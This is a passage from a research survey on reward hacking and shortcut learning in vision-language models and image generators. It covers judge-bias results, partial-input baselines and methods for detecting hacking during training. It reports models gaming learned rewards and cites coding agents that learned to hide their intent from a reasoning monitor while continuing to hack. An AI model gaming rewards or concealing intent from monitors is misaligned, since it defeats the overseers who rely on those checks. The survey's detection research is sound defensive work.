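| Judge | Wrong caption longer | Wrong caption as a list | Wrong caption upbeat |
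|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | 55.8 | 87.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, adapted | 65.7 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adapted | 84.3 | 75.5 | 91.8 |

The adapted judges use the team's own method, which doesn't change the model's weights. It runs the model on the examples and records the average output of its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. When the model judges a new pair, the method inserts the recorded averages for selected heads.

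GPT-4o chose the longer, incorrect caption in more than three quarters of the pairs. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so hard pictures alone can't explain a result this low. Something about the longer captions must have led the model to choose them. Using a stronger model therefore did not prevent this bias.

The other two columns are harder to interpret, because Chai and colleagues report no results for the original incorrect captions. If GPT-4o rejected 90% of those, its 55.8% rejection rate on lists would show that the format misled it badly. If it rejected only 56%, the format made no difference. The rewrites also changed more than one feature. For the upbeat version, GPT-4o-mini had instructions to leave out useful information, which may have made those captions easy to reject.

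The adapted judges may have learned from the examples to choose the shorter caption without looking at the picture. This shortcut would work well in the length part, where the longer caption is wrong by design. Adding pairs in which the longer caption is correct would expose it.

A run without pictures would help too, especially since the paper's sample code for PreferenceHack gives the judge an empty list of images. The paper calls its code illustrative, so the actual tests may have worked differently.

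### Removing or replacing the picture

The test of removing the image has a counterpart in research on text. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained models on the hypothesis alone. On several of ten datasets, these models did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

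Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model uses the premise even when it may not need it. They chose examples that a simple model could label correctly, in most cases from one sentence alone, then rewrote the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. A model trained on complete examples gave the new label on about 74% of the 600 edited examples, although on one kind of edit the figure was only 42%. If it had ignored the rest of the input, it would have kept giving the old label.

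The opposite mistake is to conclude that a dataset is sound because models fail when part of the input is missing. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a model on the hypothesis alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. One noun is rarely enough for a person to judge whether the premise supports the hypothesis, so the model must have found a pattern that depends on both sentences. Similarly, a VLM could need the picture only for a trivial cue, such as the marks that masking left in one benchmark.

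Removing part of the input also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that this makes the result ambiguous, because the model may be reacting to the strange input rather than showing how it normally uses the missing part. When the missing part is an image, the wording of the prompt matters too. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing.

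Elazar and colleagues replace the picture with one from another question and count how often the model's answer changes. They checked 50 replacements by hand for each dataset. On VQA v2, the answer should have changed in 92% of them, so an unchanged answer is usually a sign that the model didn't use the picture. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the new picture correctly, either. The test is stricter if the new picture has a definite answer, because the model then has to give that answer and not just a different one.

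### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer tests a VLM on 1,000 questions, with and without the images, before and after training (all the numbers are invented).

| Correct answers | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 600 | 750 | +150 |
| Without the image | 400 | 580 | +180 |
| Gap | 200 | 170 | −30 |

The gain with images is no larger than the gain without them, so all of it could come from better answering from the text alone. This is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the image on any given question.

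Like the Image Reliance Score for judges, the gap is a net figure. After training, it equals the number of questions the model gets right only with the image minus the number it gets right only without it. The same total scores with and without the image can result whether both of these numbers are small or both are large.

| After training | Image matters least | Image matters most |
|---|---|---|
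| Right both ways | 580 | 330 |
| Right only with the image | 170 | 420 |
| Right only without the image | 0 | 250 |
| Wrong both ways | 250 | 0 |

Adding the image changes whether the answer is right on 170 questions in one case and on 670 in the other. Before training, the number could have been between 200 and 1,000. The image's influence may therefore have grown even though the gap shrank. Xu's visual-hacking score avoids this problem by comparing answers question by question.

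How large the gap can be also depends on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. A gap of 17 points could be close to the maximum for one set of questions and far below it for another.

Even a record of every answer wouldn't show how the model reached it. A model asked what colour a banana is may say "yellow" out of habit when it has no picture, and may give the same answer after reading the colour from the picture. *Mirage Probes* gets its labels by comparing answers with and without the picture. It treats these labels only as a proxy for whether the model used the picture, because the answer alone can't show this.

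Asking a model the colour of a green banana would be more informative than asking it the colour of a yellow one. If the model answers "green", it used the picture. If it repeatedly answers "yellow", it either ignored the colour or misread it, and asking it to match the banana to a colour chart could help show which.

### The same item before and after training

Researchers can separate new failures from inherited ones by comparing a trained model with its starting model on the same items, but only if they grade both models' outputs. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate doesn't require them to grade both.

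Randomness in a model's answers can make failures look new. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering badly on each of 100 questions, and training changes nothing. If it answers each question once before training and once after, about 21 answers will go from good to bad and about 21 from bad to good. Only a clear imbalance between these two counts is evidence that training had an effect.

Ban and colleagues include a penalty in the reward. They can detect garbled text from a single picture, but a drift in style is harder to recognise that way, so for such problems the penalty compares the generator's picture with one that the frozen starting model made for the same prompt. The generator can learn to avoid this penalty without fixing the problem, so researchers need a separate check to know whether the problem has gone.

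### Detecting hacking during training

The simplest warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while a second score levels off or falls, and researchers already use it for image generators. Stopping the run when this happens limits the damage but, as Ba and colleagues note, does not remove the cause.

Evaluator stress tests, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, alter copies of the policy's outputs during training. They change the formatting in some copies and damage the content in others, then compare how much each change moves the score. If the formatting changes move the score more than the content changes do, recent gains are suspect. For images, the equivalent would be to change the saturation in one copy and the number of objects in another.

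A fixed benchmark such as PreferenceHack covers only known hacks, so the survey recommends training "hacker models" to find new ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a hacker policy to search for high-reward answers and an auditor network to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations. For each prompt, the difference between the representations of the preferred and rejected answers gives a direction. The method flags an answer as a suspected exploit if it scores above the preferred one but lies in a different direction.

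This test could miss over-saturation in an image generator. If the people who labelled the data tended to choose colourful pictures, colour would be part of the preferred direction, and a garish picture would look like a real improvement.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector called MOP to decide when to stop training. With Llama2-7B, a text model, this gave better results than an ordinary reward model with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 both graded the answers and identified the cases of hacking, so the evidence depends heavily on one proxy.

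*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal state as the model generates text. The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish a version fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from a control version. The monitor runs during generation, not during reinforcement learning, and hacks that a model learned from examples may look different internally from those it discovers through reward.

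The survey lists its detection methods, including the auditor and the stress tests, as methods for language models. *Mirage Probes* examined the internals of VLMs, but only after they had been trained. Xu followed a model as it trained on videos, but used its answers rather than its internal state. It is therefore still largely an open question whether internal signals can reveal hacking while a VLM or an image generator is training.

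Any of these signals may stop working once it influences training. The survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning and detected reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training, the agents learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

### Testing all three conditions

A study of saturation shows how to combine the tests to check that a feature raises the score, doesn't improve the output, and becomes stronger with training.

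1. Train a generator with the suspect reward and another copy with a different reward, using several random seeds for each. Measure saturation directly from the pixels, on the same prompts, before and throughout training. This tests condition 3.
2. Take 200 pictures from the generator trained on the suspect reward and make a second version of each, with saturation lowered to the starting model's average. Score both versions with the training reward. This tests condition 1. A harmless edit of similar size, such as a slight change to a patch of sky, would show whether editing itself affects the score.
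3. Show the same pairs to people who don't know which version is which, and ask which better meets the developer's goal. This tests condition 2.

If the more saturated version gets the higher reward in 180 pairs but people prefer it in 90, the extra colour raises the score without making the pictures better. The scores also show roughly how much colour matters. If training raised the average reward by 2.0 points and lowering the saturation removes 1.2, about 60% of the gain came from colour, assuming that the effects of colour and the other improvements are independent and add together.

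The same design works for written answers. Researchers can remove a suspect detail from an answer, score the answer again, and have people check the detail against the picture. A model that uses a visual shortcut may still answer correctly, so researchers would instead test it on pairs of pictures with different correct answers and compare its accuracy before and after training.

Benchmarks of judges, such as FRAME and PreferenceHack, don't test condition 3 because they don't train a policy. Experiments that train one against a learned scorer leave out condition 1 more often than any other. Black and colleagues didn't test it for the words above the turtles, and Hong and colleagues didn't test it for saturated colour. Condition 1 usually takes the least work to test, since it needs only an edit and a second run of the scorer.
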